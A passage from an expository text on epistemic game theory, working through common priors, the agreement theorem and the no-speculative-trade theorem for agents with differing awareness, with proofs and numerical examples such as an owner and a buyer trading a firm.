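In a finite structure, the averaging equation reduces to ordinary conditioning. Take a type τ on a space L, and let D be the set of states in L where the agent has that type. By introspection, no other type on L gives positive probability to a state in D. For any state e in D, the sum therefore reduces to

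P_i^L(e) = P_i^L(D) · τ(e).

If D has positive weight, τ(e) is P_i^L(e) / P_i^L(D), which is how an agent in Aumann's model computes her posterior after learning D.

### Checking a common prior on two levels

An example by Heifetz and colleagues has twelve states in the upper space and two in the lower. A simplified version has eight upper states and two lower states, x and y. The upper states form four pairs, A to D, and in each pair one state projects to x and the other to y.

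| Space | Weight of the state at or above x | Weight of the state at or above y |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, pair A | 1/18 | 2/18 |
| Upper, pair B | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Upper, pair C | 1/18 | 2/18 |
| Upper, pair D | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Lower | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The upper states that project to x have total weight 1/18 + 2/18 + 1/18 + 2/18 = 6/18 = 1/3, and those that project to y have total weight 2/3. The lower distribution is therefore the marginal of the upper one, so the family is projective. Each pair also keeps the ratio 1 to 2.

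The averaging equation depends on the agents' types. Suppose agent 1 can't distinguish pair A from pair B, and is aware of the richer vocabulary in both. The two pairs have total weight 1/2, so doubling their weights gives her type there, which is 1/9 and 2/9 on pair A and 2/9 and 4/9 on pair B. In pairs C and D she is unaware of the richer vocabulary, so her type lies on the lower space and gives x probability 1/3 and y probability 2/3. She has the same type at x and y.

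Take the event containing only the pair A state above x. Agent 1 is aware of this event in pairs A and B, where she gives it probability 1/9. The right side of the equation is 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18, which matches the state's weight. For the event containing only the pair C state above x, both sides are zero, the right because she gives the event no probability when she is aware of it, and the left because it omits pair C, where she is unaware of the richer vocabulary. For the event "x", which she can always express, both sides are 1/3.

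At the upper states, agent 2 has the richer vocabulary and knows which pair has occurred. In each pair, his type gives the state above x probability 1/3 and the state above y probability 2/3. At x and y, he has no information and gives x probability 1/3 and y probability 2/3. His types also average to the weights in the table, so those weights are a common prior.

Reversing the weights in pair A would violate condition 2. Agent 2 would then give x probability 2/3 in pair A and 1/3 in pair B, but the states above x in both pairs project to the same lower state, where he can have only one type. The remedy is to use separate lower states that record what agent 2 believes, as with the doctor who may or may not have taken the patient's temperature.

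### Positive weight for every type

A common prior is positive if it gives positive weight to every type of every agent. Suppose t_i(ω) lies on L, and let D be the set of states in L where agent i has that type. The formal condition is

P^S(D↑ ∩ S) > 0 for every S ⪰ L.

Because the family is projective, all these weights equal P^L(D), so checking the type's own space is enough. Heifetz and colleagues originally called such a prior "non-degenerate". Under such a prior, each agent has at most countably many types in each space, because a space can't contain uncountably many disjoint sets of positive probability.

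The common prior in the two-level illustration is positive. Agent 1's type with the richer vocabulary has weight 1/2, and her type without it has weight 1 in the lower space. Agent 2's types in the upper space have weights 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, and his type in the lower space has weight 1.

Emmy and Nicolai also have a common prior, but it isn't positive. At both a and b, Emmy assigns probability zero to a, so any average of her types does too. The only possible common prior therefore puts all the weight in the upper space on b and all the weight in the lower space on c. This prior also satisfies Nicolai's averaging equation, but it gives his type at a zero weight. A type with zero weight can have any beliefs without changing the average, which is why the agreement results need some form of positivity.

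A prior can be positive for an agent even if it gives probability zero to the richer states where she is unaware. Suppose pairs C and D had weight zero and the weights of pairs A and B were doubled. Agent 1's less aware type would still have weight 1 in the lower space, although the prior would give probability zero to every upper state where she has that type. But agent 2's types in pairs C and D would have weight zero, so the prior would no longer be positive for both agents.

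### What a prior can mean

In Aumann's model, the prior can be read as what everyone believed before receiving any information, but this reading fails when agents are unaware of some possibilities. It would mean that every agent once considered every state in the top space, and that some then lost the concepts needed to describe those states. Schipper calls the word "prior" misleading for this reason. The 1940s doctor learns about fevers by taking temperatures, but this could not make him lose a concept of AIDS he already had.

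Heifetz and colleagues make a similar point about strategies in games. A strategy lists what a player would do under each of her possible types. If she had drawn up that list beforehand, she would have been aware of all her types, and should still be aware of them after learning which one she has. Heifetz and colleagues therefore treat the full list as the game theorist's construct, and the player only has to consider types she can describe.

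The model starts with each agent's types and defines a prior as any family of distributions that averages them. Whether several agents have a common prior therefore depends on how their present beliefs fit together, and they may not have one.

This reading avoids the imaginary earlier stage, but a common prior remains a demanding assumption, as an adaptation of Steele and Stefánsson's film example shows. Suppose two people know that a film is either a thriller or a comedy and have no other information. One has never considered that a film's language might be easy or difficult, and gives each genre probability 1/2. The other has considered it, expects easy language, and therefore gives a thriller probability 2/3. If neither person's beliefs vary across the states in the top space, they have no common prior, because its marginal on the lower space would have to give a thriller probability 1/2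 to match the first person's beliefs and 2/3 to match the second's.

Under Aumann's common prior, agents' probabilities differ only because their information differs. In unawareness structures, a common prior also rules out differences that come from having an extra concept. This seems a reasonable benchmark for isolating the effect of unawareness, but the film example suggests that real people will often violate it.

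A prior can also represent long-run frequencies, such as those in records of many medical cases that include what each doctor believed and was aware of. A doctor's type can match the frequencies among cases he can't distinguish from his own, but only for events he can express. The 1940s doctor can use the proportion of patients with a fever, but not the proportion with AIDS, because he has no concept of AIDS. The records should also cover many doctors. If they came from one doctor's memory, and he had been aware of AIDS in some earlier cases, we would again have to explain how he lost the concept.

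### Starting from the top space instead

In one construction in *Knowledge, Awareness and Probabilistic Beliefs*, Sadzik (2021) makes the prior part of the model, whereas Heifetz and colleagues start with the types and ask whether a prior exists. He copies the state space once for each vocabulary and puts the prior on the copy with the full vocabulary. An agent's possibility set then lies in the copy whose vocabulary consists of the words shared by her own vocabulary and the description of the state. This matches the rule that her type at a projected state lies on the meet of two spaces.

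Starting with a prior is convenient for a modeler who wants to assume a common one. To test that assumption, it is better to start with types, because the model can then also describe people who don't have a common prior, like the two filmgoers.

The two approaches also differ over what agents do. As Heifetz and colleagues describe the 2006 version of Sadzik's work, a less aware type's action must be an average of the actions that the corresponding more aware types would take. They reject this requirement. Someone who has thought of a reason to save might buy bonds or stocks, depending on her other beliefs. If she hadn't thought of that reason, she might go shopping, which isn't an average of buying bonds and buying stocks. The requirement also means that a type in Sadzik's equilibrium may believe that another player is irrational. In Heifetz and colleagues' equilibrium, each type chooses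 what is best given her beliefs and is certain that every other type she is aware of does the same. Their position seems more convincing, since an extra concept can change which action is best even when it leaves the old probabilities the same.

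## Proving that unaware agents still cannot agree to disagree

Suppose a specialist and a family doctor each assign a probability to a patient's recovery. The specialist can think about tests the family doctor has never heard of, and the family doctor can think about things in the patient's life that the specialist has no concept of. Heifetz and colleagues proved that if the two have a positive common prior and their probabilities for recovery are common certainty, those probabilities are equal.

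The general statement is Proposition 3 of their 2013 paper. Let G be any event, and for each agent i let p_i be a number between 0 and 1. Let F be the event that every agent i gives G probability exactly p_i. Then:

If there is a positive common prior and CB^1(F) contains at least one state, p_i = p_j for all agents i and j.

There can be any number of agents, and they can have very different vocabularies. Common certainty of F guarantees that everyone is aware of G, because F and G have the same base space, so the theorem doesn't need to assume this awareness separately.

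### The proof

Let E be CB^1(F), the event that the agents' probabilities for G are common certainty, and suppose E contains at least one state. The calculation takes place in S(G), the poorest space that can express G. P is the common prior on S(G), and P(E) is the total probability of the states of E that lie in S(G).

1. **E has the base space S(G).** F has this base space, and common certainty of F has it too. So if E contains any state, it also contains that state's image in S(G).

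2. **Everyone in E is aware of G and gives it probability p_i.** E is self-evident, so at every state in E each agent is certain of E. She is therefore aware of E, and of G, which has the same base space. She is also certain that her own probability for G is p_i. Agents can be wrong about many things in this model, but introspection prevents them from being wrong about their own beliefs. So her probability for G really is p_i.

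3. **Outside E, agents give E probability zero, except perhaps at states with no weight.** The averaging equation for E is

   P(E) = Σ P(s) · t_i(s)(E), summing over the states s in S(G) where i is aware of G.

The left side equals P(E), because agent i is aware of G at every state in E. On the right side, each state s in E contributes P(s) · 1, and these contributions sum to P(E). The states outside E must therefore contribute nothing.

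4. **Averaging inside E gives p_i · P(E) = P(G ∩ E).** The averaging equation for G ∩ E is

   P(G ∩ E) = Σ P(s) · t_i(s)(G ∩ E), summing over the same states.

States outside E again contribute nothing, because G ∩ E can't be more likely than E. Inside E the agent is certain of E, so her probability for G ∩ E equals her probability for G, which is p_i. The sum is therefore p_i · P(E).

5. **P(E) is positive.** Take a state of E in S(G), and let D be the set of states in S(G) where agent i has the same type as she has there. She is certain of E at every state in D, so by the equation in step 3, P(E) is at least P(D). A positive common prior makes P(D) greater than zero.

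Dividing by P(E) gives

p_i = P(G ∩ E) / P(E) = P(G | E).

The right side is the same for every agent, so all the p_i are equal.

### How one sum can cover different vocabularies

Aumann's proof needs a set of states that both agents' cells cover, and agents with different vocabularies seemed to have no such set. The proof above constructs one by moving everyone's beliefs down to S(G).

At the true state, the specialist's type may lie on a space that describes tests and the family doctor's on one that describes the patient's home life, and neither space need be richer than the other. By Projections Preserve Posteriors, each of them assigns recovery the same probability at the image of the true state in S(G) as at the true state itself. Their types at the image can't lie on a richer space than S(G) because of confinement, or on a poorer one because both people are aware of G. Both types therefore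 lie on S(G) itself, and the part of E in S(G) works like an ordinary single-space model.

S(G) may also contain states where someone has never thought of G. At such a state she has no probability for G or for E, and the averaging equation doesn't include it. This doesn't affect the proof, since all these states lie outside E.

Once the agents are commonly certain of their probabilities for G, the rest of their vocabularies no longer matters, and the proof is close to Aumann's. It relies mainly on Projections Preserve Posteriors, so models that loosen the link between levels, such as the one in *Unawareness of Theorems*, need a separate argument.

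If the lattice contains only one space, everyone is aware of every event and the averaging equation covers all states. The theorem then reduces to Aumann's, with certainty in place of knowledge. If every state also has positive weight, E is a union of whole cells for each agent, as the self-evident event was in Aumann's proof.

In a single state space, though, a prior of this kind rules out unawareness. Fukuda (2019), in *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets*, assumes that an agent's prior is the average of her posteriors, that she knows her own posteriors, and that she gives probability 1 to anything she knows. He proves that her possibility sets must then form a partition, apart from some states with total probability zero. If the space is countable and every state has positive probability, then whenever she doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't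 know it.

Watson's posteriors do not average to his prior, because he draws no conclusion from a silent night. In this example, the three states a, b and c each have prior probability 1/3. Watson's posterior for a human intruder is 1 at a and 0 at b. At c, the silent night, he considers all three states possible, so his posterior is 1/3. These posteriors average 4/9, but the prior probability of a human intruder is 1/3. As long as he gives an intruder some probability at c, his posteriors match only priors that give the silent night probability zero.

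The averaging equation for a lattice can hold for someone who is unaware of many things, because it excludes the states where she is unaware of the event.

### An example with eight states

The lower space consists of the four states of Aumann's example, 1 to 4. The upper space splits each of them by whether a further proposition, n, is true, so it has eight states: (1, n), (1, ¬n), (2, n) and so on. The prior assigns probability 1/4 to each lower state and 1/8 to each upper state.

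Agent 1 is aware of n. She learns whether the state's number is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, but learns nothing about n. Agent 2 is unaware of n and learns nothing.

At (1, n), agent 1's type gives probability 1/4 to each of (1, n), (1, ¬n), (2, n) and (2, ¬n). Agent 2's type lies on the lower space and gives 1/4 to each of the four numbers. At the lower state 1, agent 1's type gives 1/2 to each of the numbers 1 and 2, which is the marginal of her type at (1, n), and agent 2's type is the same as at (1, n). The prior is a positive common prior. Agent 1 has two types in each space, each with weight 1/2, and agent 2's only type has weight 1.

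The numbers in the table stand for events in the lattice, so {1, 4} includes the four upper states above 1 and 4.

| Event | Agent 1's probability | Agent 2's probability | Common certainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 4} | 1/2 at every state | 1/2 | Yes |
| {1} | 1/2 at or above 1 and 2, 0 at or above 3 and 4 | 1/4 | No |
| n | 1/2 at every upper state | none | No |

For {1, 4}, both probabilities are the same at all twelve states, so E is the whole of Ω and P(G | E) is 1/2. Agent 2 thinks agent 1's belief covers two possibilities, when at an upper state it covers four. But he is right about the probability she gives to {1, 4}, the only part of her belief that matters here, because it is the same in his picture as in the full description.

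The two agents disagree about {1} at (1, n), where their probabilities for it are 1/2 and 1/4. As in the first section, where both agents were aware of everything, agent 2 isn't certain of agent 1's opinion.

Agent 2 has no probability for n, so F is empty whatever number we choose for p_2, and the theorem doesn't apply. Agent 1 is certain that agent 2 is unaware of n, and she may think he is missing something important, but they don't disagree about how likely n is. The same holds for any event that needs the concept of n, such as "the state is 1 and n is true", to which agent 1 gives probability 1/4 when she has learned {1, 2}.

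### When the extra concept carries information

In that example, n was unrelated to the events agent 2 could think about. It is harder to see why the theorem should hold if the extra concept is evidence about G.

Suppose the specialist has the result of a test that the family doctor has never heard of. The prior gives these weights:

| | Patient recovers | Patient doesn't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable result | 3/8 | 1/8 |
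| Unfavourable result | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The specialist gives recovery a probability of 3/4 after a favourable result and 1/4 after an unfavourable one. The family doctor's space can't describe the test, but its states must still record whether the specialist is optimistic, because she can have only one type in each state. So his space also has four states, one for each combination of recovery and the specialist's optimism, with the same weights.

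If the family doctor has no other information, he assigns probability 1/2 to recovery. When the result is favourable, the two disagree, but he is not certain of her opinion. If he can tell that she is optimistic, his probability becomes the prior conditional on her optimism, which is (3/8) / (3/8 + 1/8) = 3/4. Their probabilities are then common certainty and equal, even though he has no idea what her optimism is based on.

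Whether this description suits the family doctor depends on how he could have acquired such a prior. If he has seen many of her cases, he may know how often patients recover when she is optimistic, which he can learn without the concept of the test. Such a prior is much less plausible for two people who have just met.

The proof relies heavily on the common prior. The two filmgoers from the previous section, who gave a thriller probabilities 1/2 and 2/3, have no common prior. Each filmgoer's beliefs are the same at every state, so these probabilities are common certainty. They agree to disagree because one of them has an extra concept.

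Agents who differ in awareness can still agree to disagree if a new concept changes how likely one of them thinks the old possibilities are. A common prior rules out such changes, and the theorem shows that agents who have one won't agree to disagree merely because they reason about each other across different vocabularies. Conversely, people who are commonly certain of different probabilities for the same event can't have a positive common prior.

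### Why every type needs positive weight

Agents can agree to disagree if their common prior isn't positive. In one example, the top space has states in which n is true or false and the two agents are either both aware of n or both unaware of it. The space below it has one blank state.

| State | Prior weight | Agent 1's probability for n | Agent 2's probability for n |
|---|---|---|---|
| n, both aware | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
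| ¬n, both aware | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| n, both unaware | 1/2 | none | none |
| ¬n, both unaware | 1/2 | none | none |
| Blank state | 1 | none | none |

At the aware states, both agents are certain that both are aware. At all other states, their types assign probability 1 to the blank state. These types satisfy all four conditions, because the marginal of an aware type on the lower space also assigns probability 1 to the blank state.

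The weights in the table also satisfy the definition of a common prior. For any event that only the upper space can express, such as n, both sides of the averaging equation are zero, because nobody is aware of the event at any state with positive weight. The only nonempty event that the lower space can express is Ω, for which both sides are 1.

Yet at the two aware states it is common certainty that agent 1 gives n probability 0.9 and agent 2 gives it 0.1. The proof is valid through step 4, which gives 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 × 0. Step 5 fails because it divides by P(E), which is zero.

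Choosing different weights doesn't make the theorem hold. If the aware states had positive total weight w, agent 1's types would require "n, both aware" to have weight 0.9w, and agent 2's would require 0.1w. So every common prior in this structure gives the aware states zero weight. The unaware states can have all the weight because they don't restrict the probability of n, so weights of 0.99 and 0.01 would work as well as 1/2 and 1/2.

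Since the proof uses positivity only in step 5, a weaker condition is enough: the common prior only has to give E positive weight in some space that can express G. E has the same weight in all such spaces because the distributions are marginals of one another. Heifetz and colleagues give an agreement result of this kind in their appendix, as Proposition 8. The modeler then has to check one event instead of every type of every agent, and a type with zero weight elsewhere in the structure does not affect the result.

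Agreed disagreement about G has prior probability zero under any common prior. If the prior is also positive, such disagreement doesn't happen at any state, including states to which the prior gives no weight.

Zero weights can cause trouble even without unawareness. Yang and Brandenburger give an example in a single space with four states, a to d, where the common prior gives d probability 1. Alice's cells are {a, d} and {b, c}, and Bob's are {a, b, c} and {d}. The prior doesn't determine what they should believe after learning an event of probability zero. Here, Alice is certain of b when she learns {b, c}, and Bob is certain of c when he learns {a, b, c}. At b and at c, it is then common certainty that Alice gives {b} probability 1 and Bob gives it 0.

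They solve this by starting from conditional probabilities, which can be defined even when the conditioning event has probability zero. Instead of a common prior, they require the two agents to have the same probabilities conditional on any event that could be the information of both. They also require that if an agent is certain of some part of her information, that part counts as information too. If agents are also certain of their own beliefs, agreement follows without assuming positivity.

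The theorem covers only one space, but its first requirement would also rule out the disagreement over n. At the aware states, both agents have the same information, that both are aware, but they draw different probabilities from it. This seems a more direct objection to the example than the zero weights, because it identifies what is odd about the agents' beliefs. A condition like this would suit a modeler studying rare moments of awareness better than positivity would, since the prior might reasonably give those moments no weight.

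### Finite and infinite spaces

The agreement theorem also holds in infinite spaces, even with uncountably many states, as long as the events involved are measurable. Integrals replace the sums, and step 3 holds "almost everywhere", meaning outside a set of probability zero.

The lattice also does not have to be finite, because the proof works in a space that is fixed from the start, the base space of G. Heifetz and colleagues, by contrast, stated the no-speculative-trade theorem for finite structures, and Meier and Schipper extended it to infinite ones by assuming that every nonempty collection of spaces has a minimal member. Without that assumption, agent 1 might think agent 2 is less aware than she is, and think that he thinks she is less aware still, and so on down the lattice without reaching a lowest space.

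### When the probabilities are only nearly common certainty

People are seldom certain of each other's opinions at every level, so it matters whether the theorem still holds when they are only fairly confident. Economists measure this confidence with common p-belief. An event Z is p-self-evident if every agent gives it probability at least p whenever it occurs. An event F is common p-belief at a state ω if some p-self-evident event Z contains ω and every agent gives F probability at least p throughout Z. Common certainty is the case p = 1.

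Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved in 1989 that if two agents share a prior and their posteriors for an event are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this bound to 1 − p and gave an example that attains it.

For example, suppose the prior probability of a fever is 0.9, and the specialist has taken the patient's temperature but the family doctor hasn't. If the patient has a fever, the specialist gives it probability 1 and the doctor gives it 0.9, a difference of exactly 0.1. These probabilities are common 0.9-belief, because whenever the patient has a fever, both give it probability at least 0.9.

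In Aumann's example with one missing level of knowledge, the posteriors at state 1 were 1/2 and 1/3. Agent 1 is certain of the event Z = {1, 2} at both of its states, and agent 2, who can't rule out state 3, assigns it probability 2/3. The posteriors are therefore common 2/3-belief. Neeman's bound allows a difference of up to 1/3, and the actual difference is 1/6.

Recent quantitative versions concern a single space. Pacuit and Yang replace probabilities with plausibility measures, which need not be numbers, to find out which properties of belief the theorem requires. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, use two tolerances. An event A is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event B if two things hold:

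- For each agent, some event she can recognise differs from B by at most a share δ of B's probability.
- At most a share ε of B's probability lies outside A.

They bound the difference between the agents' posteriors in terms of δ and ε, and their results cover uncountable spaces and noisy communication.

Their framework can't represent unawareness just by giving an agent fewer events she can recognise. An agent who can't tell whether n is true still has the concept of n, and in their model she still has a conditional probability for it.

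Neeman's bound nevertheless carries over to a lattice with a positive common prior. Suppose F is common p-belief for some p greater than zero, and let Z be the p-self-evident event in the definition. This time the calculation takes place in the base space of Z, which can also express G. Let B_i be the set of states in that space where agent i gives Z probability at least p. She is aware of Z at all of them, so her type lies on that same space. The averaging equation then gives two facts:

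P(Z) ≥ p · P(B_i) and P(G ∩ B_i) = p_i · P(B_i)

The second holds because agent i's probability for G is p_i at every state in B_i. Her type at any such state gives Z positive probability, so she has the same type at some state in Z, where her probability for G is p_i.

Z lies inside B_i, so p_i · P(B_i) is at least P(G ∩ Z) and at most P(G ∩ Z) + P(B_i) − P(Z). Dividing these bounds by P(B_i) and comparing the two agents shows that p_1 and p_2 differ by at most 1 − P(Z)/P(B), where B is the larger of B_1 and B_2. Since P(Z)/P(B) is at least p, the difference is at most 1 − p.

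In the fever case, the limit would still be 0.1 if the specialist were also aware of AIDS and the family doctor were not. No such limit applies to the probability of AIDS itself, because the family doctor doesn't assign AIDS a probability.

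## Testing whether unaware agents will bet against each other

Two people who give an event the same probability have no reason to bet on it, because any odds that attract one of them put off the other. A speculative trade is one that people make only because their beliefs differ, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended Aumann's result to such trades, proving that if people share a prior and it is common knowledge that all of them are willing to make a speculative trade, then all of them are indifferent to it. Heifetz and colleagues contrast this result with the currency markets, where most of the huge daily volume is speculative, and use a small example to show that the result can fail when people are unaware of some possibilities.

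### An owner and a buyer

A buyer wants to purchase a firm from its owner. The firm is worth 100 if sales are high and 80 if they are low. A possible innovation would add 20 to its value, and a possible lawsuit would subtract 20. High sales (s), the innovation (n) and the lawsuit (l) each have probability 1/2 and are independent. The buyer has never thought of the lawsuit, and the owner has never thought of the innovation.

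Heifetz and colleagues model this with four spaces and 18 states. Every type gives equal probability to all the states in its space.

| True state lies in | Number of states | Buyer's type lies on | Buyer's valuation | Owner's type lies on | Owner's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_nls | 8 | S_ns | 100 | S_ls | 80 |
| S_ns | 4 | S_ns | 100 | S_s | 90 |
| S_ls | 4 | S_s | 90 | S_ls | 80 |
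| S_s | 2 | S_s | 90 | S_s | 90 |

The first row shows the real situation. The buyer considers four states possible, in which the firm is worth 120, 100, 100 and 80, so she values it at 100. In the owner's four states, it is worth 100, 80, 80 and 60, so he values it at 80.

The buyer considers only the states in the second row possible. In those states the owner's type lies on S_s, because she knows that he is unaware of the innovation and has no idea that he is worried about a lawsuit. So she is certain that he values the firm at 90. By the same reasoning, he is certain that she values it at 90.

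Suppose the price is 90. The buyer is willing to buy if she values the firm at 90 or more, and the owner is willing to sell if he values it at 90 or less. Both conditions hold in all 18 states, so it is common certainty that both are willing to trade. In the eight top states, each also expects a gain of 10. The buyer thinks she is getting a bargain from someone who has overlooked an innovation, and the owner thinks he is getting rid of a firm that may be sued.

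The buyer is certain that the owner is indifferent to trading, and the owner is certain that the buyer is indifferent. So it is not common certainty that both strictly prefer to trade, because neither is even certain that the other does.

The two expected gains can't both be accurate, since any gain to the buyer is a loss to the owner. The average value of the firm over the eight top states is 90, so on average neither of them gains at that price.

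The equal weights form a positive common prior, because each distribution is the marginal of those above it and every type has weight 1 in its own space. Under this prior, agreed disagreement about an event has probability zero, but the prior on the top space gives probability 1 to states where both people strictly want to trade.

### How this fits with the agreement theorem

The buyer and the owner agree about everything that both can express. Each assigns probability 1/2 to high sales. A contract that pays 100 if sales are high and 80 if they are low is worth 90 to both, so neither could profit from selling it to the other. They don't disagree about the innovation either, because the owner has no probability for it.

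Their valuations differ because the firm's value depends on facts outside their common vocabulary. At the state (n, ¬l, s) the firm is worth 120, but at its projection (s) it is worth 100. The truth of an event can't change in this way, because an event that holds at (s) holds at every extension of (s).

Claims about valuations may therefore not be events. For example, "The buyer values the firm at exactly 90" is true throughout S_s but false throughout S_nls, so it isn't an event. The agreement theorem concerns agents' probabilities for a single event, so it doesn't apply to these valuations.

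In a model where everyone is aware of everything, one agent's willingness to trade can reveal to the other that the trade is a bad one. In the first four-state example, agent 1 gave the event {1} probability 1/2 at state 1, and agent 2, who had no information, gave it 1/4. Both would seem to gain if agent 2 sold agent 1 a ticket that pays 1 in state 1, at a price of 3/8. But agent 1 would buy the ticket only after learning {1, 2}, when it is worth 1/2. Agent 2 can work this out and would refuse to sell.

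The buyer of the firm gets no such warning at a price of 90. She expects the owner to accept in every state she can conceive of, so she learns nothing from his acceptance.

### The same trade without probabilities

An earlier version of the example, which Heifetz and colleagues published in 2003, has no prior. The firm is worth 100, an innovation would add 10, a lawsuit would cost 10, and the price is 100. The buyer considers values of 100 and 110 possible, and the owner considers 90 and 100 possible. Each therefore sees a chance of gain from trading and no risk of loss, and thinks that the other sees the firm as worth exactly 100.

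This situation can't arise in a standard state space if the agents are never certain of anything false. Suppose both are willing to trade at every state of some self-evident event. At each of these states, both consider the true state possible, so the firm must be worth at least 100 there for the buyer to be willing to trade, and at most 100 for the owner to be. The value is then exactly 100 at every state of the event, so neither can strictly prefer to trade.

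This argument assumes that a buyer is "willing" to trade only if she can't lose in any state she considers possible. Buyers who accept some risk of loss for a larger gain can trade even in a standard model if their priors differ, so the version with probabilities needs a common prior.

### The no-speculative-trade theorem

Unawareness allows some speculative trade, but the common prior still rules out one form of it. Let v be a random variable, meaning a rule that gives each state in Ω a number, such as the value of the firm. The theorem in Heifetz and colleagues' 2013 paper concerns finite structures:

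If the agents have a positive common prior, then for any random variable v and any numbers x_1 < x_2, there is no state at which they are commonly certain that agent 1 expects v to be at most x_1 and agent 2 expects v to be at least x_2.

If such a state existed, agent 1 could sell to agent 2 at a price between x_1 and x_2, and it would be common certainty that both expected to gain.

The proof is by contradiction. Let C be the set of states where these expectations are common certainty, and suppose that C isn't empty.

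1. **Choose a minimal space.** Pick a space S that contains some states of C, while no poorer space contains any. A finite lattice always has one.

2. **Check that nobody's beliefs leave S.** At a state of C in S, each agent is certain of C, so the space of her type must contain states of C. By confinement, that space is either S or a poorer one, and no poorer space contains any. So her type lies on S.

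3. **Check that C has positive weight in S.** Take a state of C in S, and let D be the set of states in S where agent 1 has the same type. Her type is the common prior conditional on D, and it gives C probability 1. So P(C ∩ D) = P(D), which is positive because the prior is positive.

4. **Average v in two ways.** Apart from states with no weight, the part of C in S is made up of whole sets like D. Agent 1's expectation of v is at most x_1 in each of them. Adding over these sets gives

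   Σ P(s) · v(s) ≤ x_1 · P(C ∩ S), summing over the states s in C ∩ S.

Agent 2's types divide the same states differently, and adding over those types shows that the sum is at least x_2 · P(C ∩ S).

Since P(C ∩ S) is positive, x_2 can't be greater than x_1, which contradicts the assumption.

Steps 3 and 4 are nearly the same as in a single state space, but the first two steps require new work. In the proof of the agreement theorem, we used the base space of the event G as the common space for the sum. Here C need not be an event, so it may have no base space, and we have to find a suitable space among those that C reaches.

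In the owner-and-buyer example, common certainty of gains at a top state would have to extend to S_ns, where the buyer's type lies, and then to S_s, where she believes the owner's type lies. In S_s both value the firm at 90, so there are no gains.

The theorem implies the agreement theorem for two agents in a finite structure. Let v be 1 at the states in G and 0 everywhere else. Each agent's expectation of v is then her probability for G, so the two agents can't be commonly certain that these probabilities differ.

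The sum in step 4 also rules out common certainty of a weaker kind of trade, in which one agent expects to gain strictly at a given price and the other expects at least to break even. If agent 1's expectation is below the price throughout C, the sum is less than the price times P(C ∩ S). But if agent 2 is willing to buy at that price throughout C, the sum must be at least that much.

Positivity is necessary here, as it was for agreement. In the earlier example with zero weights, the two agents assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to n, so they would both accept a bet on it at even odds.

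### Would a small fee stop the trade?

Heifetz and colleagues conclude from their theorem that, given a positive common prior, arbitrarily small transaction fees rule out speculative trade. Meier and Schipper repeat this claim for unaware agents in general. To check it in the example, suppose the price is still 90, but the buyer and the owner must each pay a fee of 1 if the sale goes through.

| | No fee | Fee of 1 each |
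|---|---|---|
| Gain the buyer expects | 10 | 9 |
| Gain the owner expects | 10 | 9 |
| Gain the buyer thinks the owner expects | 0 | −1 |
| Gain the owner thinks the buyer expects | 0 | −1 |

Both still want to trade, and would do so at any fee below 10. So the corollary is false if it means that a small fee stops agents from wanting to trade.

The fee removes common certainty that both are willing to trade. The buyer is now wrongly certain that the owner would refuse, since she thinks he values the firm at 90 and he would receive only 89. The owner is wrongly certain that she would refuse to pay 91, since he thinks she values the firm at 90.

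A narrower version of the corollary follows from the theorem. If the price is x and each party pays a fee of c, the owner is willing to sell only if he values the firm at x − c or less, and the buyer is willing to buy only if she values it at x + c or more. These two numbers differ however small c is, so by the theorem, their willingness to trade can't be common certainty at any state.

Whether the trade takes place then depends on how people trade. Suppose each can leave an order with a broker, who carries out the sale if the two orders match. Leaving an order costs nothing, so the buyer might as well leave one, even though she expects no sale. If the owner does the same, the sale goes through. But if making an offer costs even a small amount, neither will make one, because each is certain that the other would turn it down. An owner who did receive an offer at that price would have to ask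 himself why the buyer made it.

Galanis (2018), in *Speculation Under Unawareness*, also concludes that unawareness can't generate speculation in settings that assume common knowledge, such as Aumann's or Milgrom and Stokey's. Without that assumption, unawareness can generate speculation, including in some settings where people speculate in equilibrium, unless awareness meets stronger conditions. Sadzik likewise finds that when common knowledge of rationality fails, his version of equilibrium allows speculative trade even with a common prior.

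So the theorem is a weak guide to how much speculation to expect. Real traders rarely have common certainty that they are all willing to trade, and many markets match orders between strangers who never consider each other's reasoning.

### Unawareness compared with delusion

Speculative trade is much easier to explain if people are deluded. Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that agents who process information badly can speculate even with a common prior. Heifetz and colleagues illustrate this with a single space of two states, each with prior probability 1/2. Whichever state is true, agent 1 is certain of the first and agent 2 is certain of the second. Their complete disagreement is common certainty, and each would bet any amount.

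An unaware agent can look deluded in a similar way. At a top state, the buyer gives all her probability to states in a different space, which doesn't contain the true state. Heifetz and colleagues therefore found it surprising that the no-speculative-trade theorem holds. Their explanation is that unaware agents are mistaken only about matters outside their vocabulary, while a common prior makes them agree on the likelihood of whatever they can both express.

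This explanation fits the owner and the buyer, but the two-state example is not a fair comparison because "common prior" means something different there. In that example, each agent conditions the prior on her possibility set, even when that set leaves out the true state. In the lattice, a prior must equal a weighted average of the agent's types. Agent 1's types average to certainty of the first state whatever the weights, and agent 2's average to certainty of the second. The two agents therefore have no common prior in the lattice's sense, so their bet does not contradict a theorem of this kind.

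A closer comparison flattens the owner-and-buyer model itself by putting all 18 states in one space and keeping the types. No type assigns probability to the eight top states, so a prior that averages the types must give them zero weight. The buyer's types never give weight to S_ls, and the owner's never give weight to S_ns. The only common prior therefore puts all its weight on the two states of S_s, where both people value the firm at 90. Under this prior the trade has probability 0, whereas it had probability 1 in the lattice's top space.

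Flattening also makes the buyer, like the agent in the two-fact example, certain of false events, such as the event that the true state lies in S_ns. In the lattice she isn't certain of any false event. If the true state is (¬n, l, ¬s), she gives probability 1/4 to its projection (¬n, ¬s), which is accurate but omits l.

She can still be badly wrong about the firm's value. At that state the firm is worth 60, but she is certain that it is worth at least 80. This isn't false certainty of an event, because "the firm is worth at least 80" holds at both states of S_s but not at all their extensions, so it isn't an event in the lattice. The distinction doesn't change her loss, but it helps to identify the cause of her mistake as a missing concept rather than faulty reasoning.

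### No common prior, and still no commonly certain bet

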